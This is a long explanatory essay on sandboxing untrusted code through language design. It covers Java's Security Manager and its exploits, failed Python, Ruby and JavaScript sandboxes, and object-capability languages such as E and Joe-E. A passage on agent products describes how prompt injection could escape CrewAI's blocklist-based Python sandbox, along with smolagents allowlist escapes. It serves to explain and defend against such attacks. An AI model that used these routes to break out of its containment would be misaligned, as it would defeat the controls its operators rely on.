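| Loading of classes that the guest should not be able to load | 31 |
| Creation of new classes with full privileges | 31 |
| Reflection used to reach private parts of objects | 28 |
| Confused deputies in the library | 22 |
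| Library methods that take only their immediate caller into account | 22 |
| Method handles, a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Errors in restoring saved objects, or confusion between types | 9 |
| Guest's code run with the library's full privileges | 7 |

The attacks fell into three classes. Single-step attacks, 46% of the total, needed only one flaw. Another 51% gained access to an internal library class and used its capabilities. The remaining 3%, two exploits, accessed private data inside the library and used it to disable the security checks.

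Only four of the exploits abused `doPrivileged`, although it looks like the riskiest part of the design because it suspends the inspection of older frames. In those four, library code explicitly raised its privileges and then called a method of the attacker's choice. Far more exploits relied on privileges that Java granted implicitly. Some library methods skipped the full inspection if their immediate caller was trusted, so an attacker could pass the check by getting any trusted class to make the call on a guest's behalf. The author of that class might not have known that it had this power. Holzinger and colleagues estimated that changing these methods would have made 22 of the 61 exploits infeasible. They found explicit grants easier to control than implicit ones, but wanted more studies before treating this as settled.

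Java protected its internal classes roughly as a capability system would, since code that obtained a reference to one could use it without further checks. Holzinger and colleagues considered this too hard to do securely and preferred permission checks. However, Java had adopted only part of the capability approach. Programs could still look up classes by name and use reflection to reach private data, which broke two of the conditions Van Cutsem lists for an object-capability language. Joe-E, a later subset of Java, removed such routes. Java's designers tried to block them with a list of packages that untrusted code must not access, which grew from four packages in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 version of Java 8.

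The percentages reflect what researchers at one company, Security Explorations, looked for as well as what criminals used, because the company supplied 52 of the 87 exploits. Vendors often patched one route to a flaw but left its cause in place, and attackers switched to another route. This finding does not depend on the sample's exact make-up. One exploit for a 2013 version of Java 7 still worked, with minor changes, on a version of Java 8 released years later.

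*Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (Coker et al., 2015) examined how legitimate open-source programs used the sandbox. Java allowed a program to replace or reconfigure its Security Manager while running, and attackers depended on this. The applications that confined hostile code did not use this flexibility. Coker and colleagues derived two simple rules, one restricting changes to the Security Manager and the other restricting how code could gain privileges, which together stopped ten exploits without breaking the legitimate programs. A less flexible sandbox would thus have been safer, with almost no drawback for those who used it for its main purpose.

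### Oracle's reasons for removal

Oracle took over Java when it bought Sun in 2010. In 2021 Mullan proposed retiring the Security Manager in *JEP 411* (a JEP is a formal proposal for a change to Java). Much of his argument was that, as the library grew, checks that were feasible in eight packages had spread to hundreds of places, governed by dozens of permissions that could combine in unexpected ways. Some permissions allowed a series of harmless operations that together should have required a stronger permission, much as combining two safe policies in Safe-Tcl could produce an unsafe one. By the time of *JEP 486*, more than 1,000 library methods had to check permissions and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges. The developers had to review every change to these methods, although hardly anyone enabled the Security Manager.

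Mullan also argues that the permissions were brittle. A developer might want only to stop a program from reading files outside one folder. But once the Security Manager was on, the program also needed permission for every other sensitive operation it performed, such as writing files, and it failed if the developer overlooked one. Java had no way to allow everything except reading those files. A program also needed the permissions required by any library it called, unless the library's author had used `doPrivileged` carefully, because stack inspection would reach the program's frame.

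The easiest way to stop the errors was to grant `AllPermission`, which allows everything. Mullan and Buckley report that few applications enabled the Security Manager, and that most of those granted `AllPermission` and so lost its benefits. Elastic's *Breaking changes in 6.2* says that the search engine Elasticsearch would no longer accept the permission in production because it "effectively disables the security manager".

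Mullan says that the checking algorithm also slowed programs, often unacceptably, which is why Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line. An article on Foojay, a website for Java developers, disputes part of this account, denying that walking through the stack made the Security Manager slow.

Finally, Mullan observes that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software issues on an industry list from 2020. Many modern attacks involve no untrusted code and instead send malicious data, such as a hostile XML document, to a trusted program. The Security Manager also could not stop leaks through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. The figure of 19 is a good reason for Oracle to put its effort elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how well the Security Manager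 confined untrusted code, since most of the list concerns other problems.

Oracle's account comes from the people who had to maintain the Security Manager, and some who relied on it disagreed. One developer conceded on an OpenJDK mailing list in July 2021 that it had problems, but called it "the only authorization layer we have". Such objections seem to have been rare. When Oracle's Java team announced the next step in Inside Java (2024), it cited the "near absence of community feedback" since the first warnings in Java 17. Mullan and Buckley add that several projects, including the web server Tomcat and the build tool Ant, had dropped support for the Security Manager in the meantime.

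### Did the sandbox fail, or did applets?

Another explanation for the Security Manager's end is that applets lost for reasons unrelated to permissions. The browser had to start a Java virtual machine and fetch an applet's classes before the applet could appear, and applets became known for starting slowly. Contrary to the promise of 1996, applets also came to depend on a separate Java plug-in that users had to install and update. JavaScript was part of every major browser and started immediately.

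The dates support this explanation for applets. *JEP 504* (Race, 2024) reports that browser vendors were already removing applet support when Java 9 marked applets as obsolete in 2017. Oracle removed the browser plug-in from its Java kit in 2018, seven years before it disabled the Security Manager. The limits on applets cannot have been decisive either, because JavaScript in web pages also had no general access to the user's files and still won out over applets. Security flaws probably did hurt applets, since browser makers have good reason to drop a plug-in that attackers repeatedly escape. But those flaws were failures to enforce the limits and don't show that the limits were too strict.

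Few server applications used the Security Manager in more than twenty years, even though slow start-up matters much less on servers and nobody needs a browser plug-in there. Mullan names Elasticsearch as one of a handful of applications that came with policies for their own operations. Microsoft's .NET, which did not depend on Java applets, also no longer supports permission-based access control. Slow start-up and the plug-in can explain why applets disappeared from web pages, but the trouble on servers lay mostly with the permission scheme, because developers had to write a complete list of rights when they usually wanted to forbid only one or two things.

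The development tool NetBeans replaced the Security Manager with a custom version that stopped plug-ins from calling `System.exit`, which would have shut down the whole program. Oracle's developers built several prototypes of a replacement for such uses, but decided that the requirements were too varied. *JEP 486* instead shows how a separate tool can rewrite a program's bytecode to block calls to `System.exit`.

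### After the Security Manager

In 2021, Java 17 began warning people who used the Security Manager. *JEP 486* permanently disabled it in Java 24, in March 2025, and *JEP 504* removed the applet classes from Java 26 a year later. Recent versions of Java print an error and exit if started with the old option to enable the Security Manager. Its classes remain for compatibility, so old programs can still contain calls to it. Foojay's *Upgrading from Java 21 to 25* (2026) describes this behavior as of October 2026, and none of the new features that InfoQ (2026) lists for Java 27 removes the remaining classes. The Java 26 documentation for the class, OpenJDK's *Class SecurityManager*, states that the feature "no longer exists" and has no replacement.

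Mullan and Buckley advise developers to confine Java programs as they would any others, with containers, virtual machines or operating system restrictions. These are widely used and easier to learn than the Security Manager. But they cannot normally give a plug-in fewer rights than the program that loaded it, and the Security Manager's remaining users needed to do this. Elastic's *Scripting and the Java Security Manager* describes how Elasticsearch ran with the Security Manager enabled by default, partly to confine scripts in languages that could otherwise write files and contact other servers. OpenSearch, a similar search engine, used it to restrict plug-ins' access to files, network connections and other resources, as Kumar and Perkins (2025) explained in a conference talk about the alternatives.

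These projects have since built narrower substitutes. Elastic's *Entitlements* describes a list of rights that Elasticsearch can grant to plug-ins, such as managing threads. OpenSearch 3.0 replaced the Security Manager with a Java agent, a component that modifies other classes as they load, to add checks to sensitive operations. Developers of Apache Solr, another search engine, have proposed adapting the same code. They say that without it, nothing within Java 24 or later would stop a Solr plug-in from opening unauthorised files, making network connections, starting other programs or shutting Solr down. Such checks may work better against careless plug-ins than hostile ones. Mullan and Buckley warn that truly malicious code has "innumerable ways" around the interception of library calls.

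Java kept the part of its original defences that works without a policy. The language still prevents a program from forging references or reading past the end of an array, and the virtual machine still verifies bytecode and manages memory automatically. Every Java program benefits, because nobody has to write a list of permissions first. Oracle has also strengthened the boundaries between modules, which keep ordinary code out of Java's internal classes. About half the exploits that Holzinger and colleagues studied targeted those classes.

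## Safe subsets cut from Python, Ruby and JavaScript, 1995 to 2026

Sun designed Java with untrusted code in mind, but developers who wanted to run strangers' Python or Ruby had to start from languages meant for trusted programs. They usually tried to make the language safe with a blocklist of dangerous features that untrusted code could not use, rather than an allowlist, which forbids everything it does not name.

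### Python's padded cell

In the mid-1990s Python gained two modules for running untrusted code, rexec and Bastion. Python's *Restricted Execution* describes the arrangement as a "padded cell" that the host program builds for the untrusted code. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used this arrangement to run applets.

The guest could use ordinary Python names, but the host decided what some of them did. When the guest called `open`, it got the host's replacement, which took the same arguments but could reject them. For the contract task, the host would write a version of `open` that reads files from one folder and writes only the summary. This is much like a Safe-Tcl alias, except that the guest's author doesn't have to learn new commands.

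rexec withheld only three of Python's built-in functions. According to the manual page, Python's *rexec*, its developers listed the exceptions because "by far the majority of built-in functions are harmless", and they promised to add any dangerous function that Python gained later. For built-in library modules they used an allowlist, with 18 entries. The default policy was loose. A guest could not write files or use the network, but it could read any file on the disk, and nothing limited its use of time or memory.

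Python also hid certain attributes (named parts of an object) from restricted code, such as a function's link to the global variables around it. The list of hidden attributes soon became outdated as the language changed. One contributor to the mailing-list thread *recec & Bastion ?* explained that Python's redesigned classes had given restricted code a way around the read-only rule for files, and that many handy new attributes were also security holes. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, disabled both modules in January 2003 because they were "not secure in Python 2.2 or 2.3", and called this sabotage in the change log *python/dist/src/Lib rexec.py* (Van Rossum, 2003). Python 3 dropped rexec.

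### Three years of pysandbox

In 2010 a developer called Tav wrote a new Python sandbox and challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Victor Stinner, one of those developers, still thought the idea had promise and built pysandbox on it. Stinner (2011) explained in *Python jails* that guest code started with an empty namespace. Stinner then used an allowlist for built-in functions and a blocklist for the attributes of objects.

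*The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes a series of flaws in pysandbox. Three months after the first release, someone found that a guest could alter the table of built-in functions. Stinner blocked the common operations that made this possible, but someone then found another. Further flaws followed seven months later. Stinner also removed the time limit because it could not interrupt functions written in C. In 2013, participants in a security challenge found two more flaws in less than a day. One leaked text from files through an error message, and the other let a guest reach the host's variables through debugging information.

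Stinner concluded from the leaking error message that the design could not work. Blocking `open` achieves little if a function with no obvious connection to files can also read them. To find every such function, a reviewer would have to examine the core of Python's standard interpreter, which contained more than 126,000 lines of C. Giving guest code a small environment does not greatly reduce the amount of C code that must be trusted. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, quotes Stinner's later estimate that access to text strings alone exposes about 20,000 lines.

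The fixes had also made pysandbox nearly useless. Guests could no longer delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data structures, and hosts could not pass them arbitrary objects. Stinner, who had once hoped to make pysandbox part of Python itself, judged it impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. Several companies had asked about using it in production. The pysandbox README now includes the advice to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite", which means confining the whole Python process with the operating system.

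### Every path has to be closed

Stinner blamed Python's introspection, its form of reflection. In a reflective language, an object has links to things its programmer never mentioned. An object links to its class, which links to related classes. A function links to the module that defined it, and an error links to the calls in progress when it occurred. Debuggers and testing tools need these links.

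Let S be the set of objects that a host gives to a guest, and R(S) everything the guest can reach from S by following any number of links. Let D be the set of dangerous objects, such as the function that opens files. The sandbox holds only if

R(S) ∩ D = ∅

In an object-capability language, guest code can follow only the links that an object's author chose to expose, so the host can work out which objects the guest can reach and keep that set small. In ordinary Python, guest code can reach most of the running interpreter even if the host gives it only a number. A blocklist removes links one at a time and has to break every path to a dangerous object, whereas an attacker needs only one path that the blocklist's author missed. Each new version of the language adds links, usually added by people who are not thinking about sandboxes.

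### Ruby's safety levels

Ruby built its restrictions into the interpreter. A variable called `$SAFE` set the restriction level, from 0 to 4. Ruby also marked data from outside the program as tainted, and the mark travelled with the data, a simple form of information-flow control. At level 1, Ruby blocked the execution of tainted text as code. Level 4 was a sandbox in which guest code could not read or write files, contact servers or modify existing classes.

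In 2013, Maeda announced in *Remove $SAFE* that Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, had agreed to drop level 4. Maeda believed only one application used it. A developer replied that his company had run third-party plug-ins at level 4 since about 2006 to keep buggy ones from destroying users' files. He added that he would not bet anything valuable on level 4 stopping a malicious plug-in.

In the same discussion, Charles Nutter, a developer of JRuby, which runs Ruby on the Java virtual machine, explained that the levels were hard to maintain because nearly every piece of C code in Ruby and its extensions had to check the level and preserve the taint marks. A single omission created a security hole. When Nutter removed taint checks from JRuby, some small operations ran 10 to 15% faster. Nutter recommended Java's permissions instead, which several websites already used to confine visitors' Ruby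 programs. Another participant objected that a single missing check could defeat those too. A third, Nathan Zook, predicted that developers given detailed permissions would see their programs fail and then turn the security off. Many Java developers did roughly that by granting `AllPermission`.

Taint tracking lasted a few years longer. Naruse showed in *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust* that by 2019 the standard library for connecting Ruby applications to web servers did not mark visitors' input as tainted, so the checks did not apply to it. Ruby's developers removed the tracking in version 2.7 and made `$SAFE` an ordinary variable in 3.0.

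### vm2 ends and returns

Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser and gives programs access to files and the network. The library vm2 runs a guest in the same Node.js process as its host. It wraps each object that passes between them in a proxy, an object that intercepts every operation on the original. If vm2 fails to wrap even one host object, the guest can follow that object's links to the rest of the host.

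*The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (Vonblankenburg, 2023) reports that more than 200,000 projects on GitHub used vm2 in 2023. vm2 had no security advisories in its first eight years, then eight in a year, seven of them within four months. A clean record may therefore mean only that few people have looked for flaws. In July 2023 vm2's creator, Patrik Simek, ended the project with two escapes unfixed. Its main contributor explained that Node.js itself was intercepting some of the guest's calls, so objects got through without a proxy, a problem that more volunteers could not have fixed from inside vm2.

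Simek revived vm2 in October 2025. heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* found no stated reason for this, and reported a critical flaw the following January: vm2 filtered one version of a function but not another. In May 2026, CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026) reported thirteen more critical flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) lists one of these as present only on Node.js 25. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* describes another escape, which affected Node.js 26 and bypassed an earlier fix that had removed particular functions. In September, OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass* (2026) described a critical flaw in the code that controls which outside modules a guest may load.

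The maintainers of vm2 now write in its README that people will probably find new escapes. They urge stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources, and suggest vm2 for cases such as plug-ins from vetted authors. One alternative they list, isolated-vm, gives the guest a separate area of memory within the JavaScript engine. Another alternative for Node.js, *secure-eval-worker* (Collina, 2026), uses essentially the same design as Safe-Tcl's pair of interpreters from 1993. It runs the guest in a separate worker and gives it access to anything outside only through functions that the host supplies.

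### Blocklists inside agent products

Some developers of AI agents have again tried to restrict Python. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, had a tool that ran code actions in a container. If the container software was unavailable, the tool silently fell back to a Python sandbox that blocked a list of modules. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) reports that the list omitted a module that can call C functions directly, so an attacker could use prompt injection to escape the sandbox. CrewAI first planned to add the missing module to the list. By May 2026 it had removed the tool and was advising users to run code in external sandboxes.

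n8n, an automation platform with AI features, checked the parsed structure of users' programs before running them. Researchers found gaps in both its JavaScript and its Python checks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws Allow RCE* reported in January 2026. SecurityWeek traced the JavaScript flaw to a deprecated statement that the parser still accepted. Old features, which few programmers remember, can defeat a blocklist as easily as new ones.

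### Languages that start empty

When Stinner gave up, one reply in *The pysandbox project is broken* suggested keeping only features known to be harmless, or switching to Lua. Lua is a small language for embedding in other programs. It looks up every global name in a table called the environment, and the host can give each guest its own table. For the contract task, this is enough:

```
local env = { readContract = readContract, writeSummary = writeSummary }
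local guest = load(source, "guest", "t", env)
guest()
```

The guest in `source` can call the two functions in `env`. It cannot open any other file or print, because `env` does not contain the functions for doing so. The `"t"` makes Lua accept only source text, since Lua does not verify precompiled code. The guest can also use Lua's string functions, because every string links to them, but Lua values have few automatic links of this kind.

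In return, the guest loses most existing Lua libraries. The host's author must write each added function as carefully as a Safe-Tcl alias, and must limit time and memory separately. Coghlan (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, considered even Lua hard to secure inside the host's process, though it exposes much less code to attack than Python or Java. Errors in the interpreter also remain a danger. In October 2025 Redis, a database that runs users' Lua scripts, patched a critical memory error that had been in its Lua interpreter for about 13 years.

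RestrictedPython, which the web framework Zope uses for scripts that people write through a web page, comes from a full language but works mainly by allowlist. It compiles a program only if every kind of statement in it is on a permitted list. It rejects names that begin with an underscore, which rules out most of Python's reflective attributes, and it rewrites every access to an attribute:

```
contract.text                   # what the guest's author writes
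_getattr_(contract, "text")     # what Python runs
```

RestrictedPython rewrites attribute reads as calls to `_getattr_`, a function the host supplies to decide which attributes a guest may read. Caja later rewrote JavaScript in a similar way. RestrictedPython guests can't use most Python libraries, and the host has to write the checking functions. One escape used a form of error handling, new in Python 3.11, that the developers had added to the permitted list. They fixed the escape in 2025 by removing that form.

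These cases support a rule: adding permitted things to an empty language has fared better than removing dangerous things from a full one.

### Allowlists that leaked

Some allowlists have failed as badly as blocklists. smolagents is a library from the AI company Hugging Face whose agents write their actions in Python. The *smolagents documentation* describes a Python interpreter that the company rebuilt from scratch, with imports disabled by default. But NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* records a 2025 flaw that let attackers escape the interpreter through modules and functions on the allowlist. Users can extend the allowlist so that the model can write more flexible programs, but NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents A Hidden Risk in Insecure smolagents CodeAgent Usage* advises against this and recommends writing a narrow tool for each service the agent needs.

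SandboxJS, a JavaScript library that also uses an allowlist, had four flaws with the maximum severity score in February 2026. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in SandboxJS* (2026) lists causes including host values that reached guest code unwrapped and checks that relied on functions the guest code could replace.

The clearest exception is SCI, an interpreter for the language Clojure that offers only the functions and classes its host permits. In November 2026 its author, Borkent, warned in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* against using it as a sandbox inside JavaScript programs. A few basic functions that SCI permits by default can read any property of a JavaScript object, and guest code can use those properties to reach the whole host. Borkent decided not to restrict the functions because existing programs depend on them. In a poll, everyone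 who used SCI as a sandbox ran it on the Java virtual machine, which the warning does not cover.

In terms of the earlier formula, these allowlists controlled S but not R(S). A short list of permitted names gives little protection if one of them leads to an object that reflection links to many others. Lua's environments work better partly because the values inside them lead to few other objects. In some typed languages, the compiler can reject reflective operations, as it does in Safe Haskell and Scala's safe mode. For agents, developers can also write a new interpreter, such as Monty for Python, or a new language.

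Mohammadi (2025), in *Pel, A Programming Language for Orchestrating AI Agents*, chose a new language because restricting a model's Python is "extremely difficult". Python's grammar runs to hundreds of lines, while Pel's fits on a page. A developer can delete a feature from Pel's grammar, and the software that generates the model's output then blocks any text that breaks the remaining rules, so the model cannot write the forbidden operation. Mohammadi argues that this removes the need for complex sandboxing. But Pel's published grammar accepts almost any string of characters as a name, so a developer who wants that guarantee must first replace this rule with a list of permitted names and then make sure that each listed function is safe.

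## Object-capability languages: E and Joe-E, 1997 to 2010

In Python, guest code could follow links from a harmless object to a dangerous one. The language E has no such links. Mark Miller, Dan Bornstein and others created it at Electric Communities in 1997, according to PLDB, a database of programming languages. Its predecessor, Original-E, was a set of extensions to Java. The company released E as open source when its business plans changed. *Robust Composition*, Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, sets out the theory behind the language.

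### Four ways to get a reference

In an object-oriented program, each object combines some data with the code that works on it. Objects interact by sending messages along references, and a message can carry further references. Miller's model adds one prohibition, which is that objects may not interact in any other way. They cannot forge a reference, look inside another object, or leave a reference in a global variable for someone else to find. An object B can then come to hold a reference to an object C in only four ways:

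| Way | What happens | Example from the contract task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | B already refers to C when the analysis begins | The host starts with a reference to the disk |
| Parenthood | B creates C | The guest creates a word counter |
| Endowment | A, which refers to C, creates B and builds the reference into it | The host creates the guest with a reference to the contracts folder |
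| Introduction | A, which refers to both, sends B a message containing C | The host later sends the guest a second folder |

Endowment and introduction both require an object that already has access to C, a rule Miller phrases as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no references between them can never become connected, because no object can introduce them.

This lets a host find an upper limit on a guest's access before running it. The host starts from the guest's first references and follows every reference held by the objects it reaches. The guest's actual access is usually much narrower, because an object between the guest and the disk may respond to only a few harmless requests. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, used this method to review a web server. They started with the upper limit, then read the code of the few objects between an application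 and something valuable.

The object-capability model has no permission list because the reference is itself the permission. With a list, someone has to decide who belongs on it each time people share something. Ihab Awad, an engineer on Google's Caja project, recalls this problem in *Google Caja*. If a user drags an item called "My neighborhood" into another document, someone has to decide whether that document joins the permission list for "Bob's bagels", which is part of the neighbourhood. If the user passes a reference instead, whoever receives it can use it, and no list needs updating.

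Permission lists also work poorly for small, short-lived programs. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that a list must name the holders of rights, which is hard when those holders constantly appear and disappear. Real systems therefore list user accounts, and every program a user starts gets that user's rights. In a capability system, each running copy of a program, or each object within it, can have its own rights.

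### The contract task in E

In simplified E, the guest for the contract task could look like this:

```
def makeSummariser(contracts, summary) {
    def summariser {
        to run() {
            for name in contracts.list() {
                summary.append(shorten(contracts.read(name)))
            }
        }
    }
    return summariser
}
```

`shorten` is the guest's own function and only calculates. The guest's code contains no file paths and no command for opening files. The host supplies both references:

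```
def contracts := readOnly(disk.folder("/home/ann/contracts"))
def summary := appendOnly(disk.file("/home/ann/summary.txt"))
makeSummariser(contracts, summary).run()
```

The variable `disk` exists only in the host's code, so the guest cannot use it. But a plain reference to the folder would let the guest change the contracts as well as read them. The host therefore wraps the folder in an object that offers less:

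```
def readOnly(folder) {
    def reader {
        to list() { return folder.list() }
        to read(name) { return folder.child(name).getText() }
    }
    return reader
}
```

Capability programmers call this attenuation, which means making a weaker capability from a stronger one. `reader` holds the folder privately and responds to two requests, neither of which writes or deletes anything. It returns each contract's text rather than the file object, which the guest could use to overwrite the contract. `appendOnly` works the same way and offers only `append`.

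The wrapper resembles a Safe-Tcl alias, but a mistake in it does less harm. An alias ran with all the host's rights, so a careless one could expose the whole disk. `reader` can access only the folder passed to it, so a mistake there can at most give the guest too much power over the contracts.

This holds only if the folder object gives no access to anything outside the folder. Java's standard file class does give such access, because it has a method that returns a file's parent folder. Mettler and colleagues note that a program could call this method repeatedly to get from any one file to the whole disk.

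### Taking access back

The host may want to end the guest's access once the summary is finished. It cannot take back a reference, but it can give the guest a forwarder in place of the real object and later switch the forwarder off:

```
def makeRevocable(target) {
    var on := true
    def forwarder {
        match [verb, args] {
            if (!on) { throw("revoked") }
            return E.call(target, verb, args)
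        }
    }
    def offSwitch {
        to turnOff() { on := false }
    }
    return [forwarder, offSwitch]
}
```

The `match` line accepts any message. While `on` is true, the forwarder passes each message to the target and returns the answer, so the guest can use it like the original `reader`. The host keeps `offSwitch`, and after the host calls `turnOff`, every message the guest sends through the forwarder produces an error. If the guest has given the forwarder to other objects, they lose access too. David Redell described this design in 1974, and Miller calls it the caretaker pattern.

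A caretaker is not enough to revoke access when the target returns references to other objects. If the contracts folder has subfolders and `reader` returns a reference to one, the guest can keep using that reference after the host switches off the forwarder. Miller's solution is the membrane, which puts a forwarder around every reference that crosses it in either direction and connects all the forwarders to the same switch. It leaves text and numbers unwrapped because the host cannot take back data that the guest's program has already read.

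### What E left out and what it added

E programs cannot share changeable global variables. Java has such variables, called static fields, and they would defeat the model because two guests with no references to each other could exchange references or data through one. Safe-Tcl's shared storage created the same danger. E also has no ambient access to files or the network, so newly loaded code can only calculate until someone passes it a reference.

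Neither restriction limits calculation. Mettler and colleagues explicitly leave a guest's computing power unrestricted in Joe-E because it is hard to stop code from using up processor time or memory.

E extended references across the network, so an object on one computer can send a message to an object on another. A reply may take a long time to arrive, and a program that waited for each one would be slow. E therefore returns a promise, an object that stands for a result that does not exist yet. The program can register code to run when the result arrives and continue with other work.

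It can also send messages to the promise straight away:

```
def folder := server <- getFolder("contracts")
def text := folder <- read("acme.txt")
```

The arrow `<-` sends a message without waiting for the answer. When the second line runs, the program does not have the folder yet, but E can send the second request to the server right behind the first. Miller calls this promise pipelining. A chain of ten requests takes about as long as one round trip across the network, instead of the ten that ordinary calls would need. General Magic had wanted to avoid the same delays by sending the whole program to the server. Pipelining is less general, because an E program still has to wait whenever an answer determines which request to send next.

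Each group of objects in E runs an event loop, which handles one message at a time. Without it, a guest could call an object while another part of the program was halfway through changing that object. Miller treats the event loop as a security measure as well as a convenience, because a hostile guest could deliberately make its call at the worst moment.

### Joe-E, a checked subset of Java

Programmers who wanted these protections from E had to learn a new language. Adrian Mettler and David Wagner at Berkeley, with Tyler Close, tried to provide the same protections in Java with Joe-E. Every Joe-E program is an ordinary Java program that passes a checker. The checker never changes the code, so programmers could keep their compiler, debugger and editor.

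The checker bans Java features that would let a reference travel by an unexpected route:

- Static fields may hold only data that can never change.
- Code may not include native methods, which are written in another language and can ignore Java's rules.
- Errors that a program throws may not carry changeable objects. Otherwise an error could take a private reference past the code that was meant to guard it.
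- Code may not catch serious failures such as running out of memory, or run clean-up code after them. A failure of this kind can leave an object half-changed, and a hostile caller could cause one deliberately.
- Code may use reflection only in a restricted form that respects private data.

Java's standard library was a bigger problem than the language, because much of it gives any caller access to the disk or network. Mettler and colleagues went through library classes one by one and allowed only the methods that fitted the capability rules, a process they call taming. Some useful methods were unsafe only in a special case. For example, one method for opening a file inside a given folder treats the name as a path on the whole disk if the program passes `null`, Java's empty reference, in place of the folder. Joe-E hides this method and offers a replacement that first checks that the folder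 argument is not `null`.

These restrictions make programs much easier to review. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a log that other code can add entries to but whose existing entries it can't change. In Joe-E, a reviewer can confirm this by reading only the log's class, which has about ten lines. In ordinary Java, the reviewer would have to read the entire program, since code anywhere in it could use reflection to reach the log's private contents.

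A method's declared types can also serve as a policy. One example is a plug-in that decodes images. It receives bytes and returns bytes, and the checker has confirmed that objects of its type can never change. The plug-in therefore cannot contact a server, and it cannot remember one image and reveal it while decoding the next. A host could treat the contract task the same way by reading each file itself and giving the guest only the text. The guest would then need no capabilities, and it could reveal a contract's text only in its answer, leaving aside covert channels such as timing.

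### How much Java was left

Mettler and colleagues expected most existing Java programs to fail the checker, though they did not measure how many would. They said that converting old code was not a goal, because even a program that passed would seldom be structured to separate authority. They also expected only a relatively small fraction of the classes in Java's library to be valid Joe-E as written. The part they had tamed was "small, but sufficient for writing useful programs".

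Mettler, Wagner and others had earlier converted an open-source library for reading HTML, originally more than 10,000 lines of Java, to Joe-E. Waterken is a server that runs web applications from people who do not trust one another inside a single Java virtual machine. It had about 13,000 lines of Joe-E, but another 4,000 lines, roughly a quarter of the code, still had to be in unrestricted Java. Unrestricted Java can break Joe-E's guarantees, so those lines needed the same careful review as any other Java program.

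The Joe-E team did not find the restrictions a serious problem in their own programs. They came to prefer their replacement for Java's clean-up code, which Joe-E bans, because in Java's version a second error could hide the first. But they were experts in capabilities writing new code, which is the easiest case. They thought most programmers would need training. Where that was impractical, they suggested that an expert design the program as separate modules with few rights each, for other programmers to fill in.

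### The DarpaBrowser review

The best-known outside test of E was a 2002 security review funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It covered the language, a web browser written in E called the DarpaBrowser, and a desktop system called CapDesk. Marc Stiegler was the main developer of the browser and CapDesk. For the exercise, the browser's rendering engine, which turns a page's source into text and pictures, was assumed to be hostile, and the rest of the browser had to confine it.

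This was a demanding test, because a rendering engine handles everything the user reads on the web. An ordinary browser of the time would have run the engine with all the user's rights. In E, the engine was an object that could use only the references the browser gave it.

The reviewers were Wagner, later one of Joe-E's designers, and Dean Tribble. They examined the browser's design and E's list of permitted Java library methods. According to Mettler and colleagues, they found that E's developers had inadvertently allowed a number of methods that broke the capability rules. The fault was in the list rather than the rules. Like the developers of other allowlists, E's developers had permitted something that gave programs more access than they realised.

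Wagner evidently thought the approach worth pursuing. Miller, Yee and Shapiro report that Wagner once believed permission lists and capabilities were about equally expressive, until one of the three argued otherwise. Tribble was less of an outsider, since Miller's thesis names Tribble as a co-author of earlier papers and as someone who kept E's development going.

Joe-E's designers tried to avoid the same mistakes by checking each method before allowing it and leaving it out when unsure. They still thought they might have missed some, and called taming "a substantial weakness in our approach". The list of allowed methods also needs attention whenever Java changes. The Joe-E project's notes describe a release that fixed a flaw before it could appear with Java 1.6 and a new version of the list. Capability languages thus have a smaller version of the Security Manager's problem, because reviewers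 must judge every permitted library method correctly but can ignore the ones they leave out.

### Could capabilities be confined or revoked at all?

Some security researchers rejected capabilities for more basic reasons. *Capability Myths Demolished* disputes three common beliefs: that capabilities are equivalent to access control lists, that nobody can revoke them, and that a system cannot stop them from spreading.

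A host can revoke a guest's access by using Redell's forwarder, an object that relays the guest's messages until the host turns it off. The guest keeps its capability for good, as critics said, but the capability is useless once the forwarder is off. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro trace the supposed proofs of impossibility to a method that covered only who held which permissions, and not what the objects in between would do with a message.

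Wallach and colleagues objected in their 1997 paper on Java that two programs able to exchange references could share their capabilities without the system's approval, so every program with a capability had to be trusted to protect it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro quote this objection and answer that a program can pass a capability only to an object it already has a reference to. A host that doesn't want the summariser to share the contracts with another guest can therefore create the two without any connection between them. The KeyKOS operating system had confined programs this way for years.

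Earl Boebert described a harder case in 1984. Military systems often require that secret information never flow to a less secret level, so programs at the secret level may read ordinary files but not write to them. In Boebert's example, a program at the ordinary level has a capability for writing to an ordinary file, and it stores that capability in the file. A program at the secret level may read the file, so it can get the capability and use it to write secrets there.

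The reply is that Boebert's example treats capabilities as data. E and most other capability systems keep the two separate, so permission to read a file's text doesn't include permission to extract references from it. These systems can therefore allow only data to cross between the levels. Shapiro and Weber had formally verified in 2000 that a system with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce this rule.

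Gutmann (2015) criticized the paper on a cryptography mailing list, writing that one could demolish the myths about almost anything, including monorails and communism, with well-chosen examples and "theoretical solutions that don't necessarily have to work in practice". The criticism is unfair on the narrow points, because the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS did confine programs and revoke access. But few people used those systems, and the paper contains little about what it is like to write ordinary software with capabilities.

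### Objections from practice

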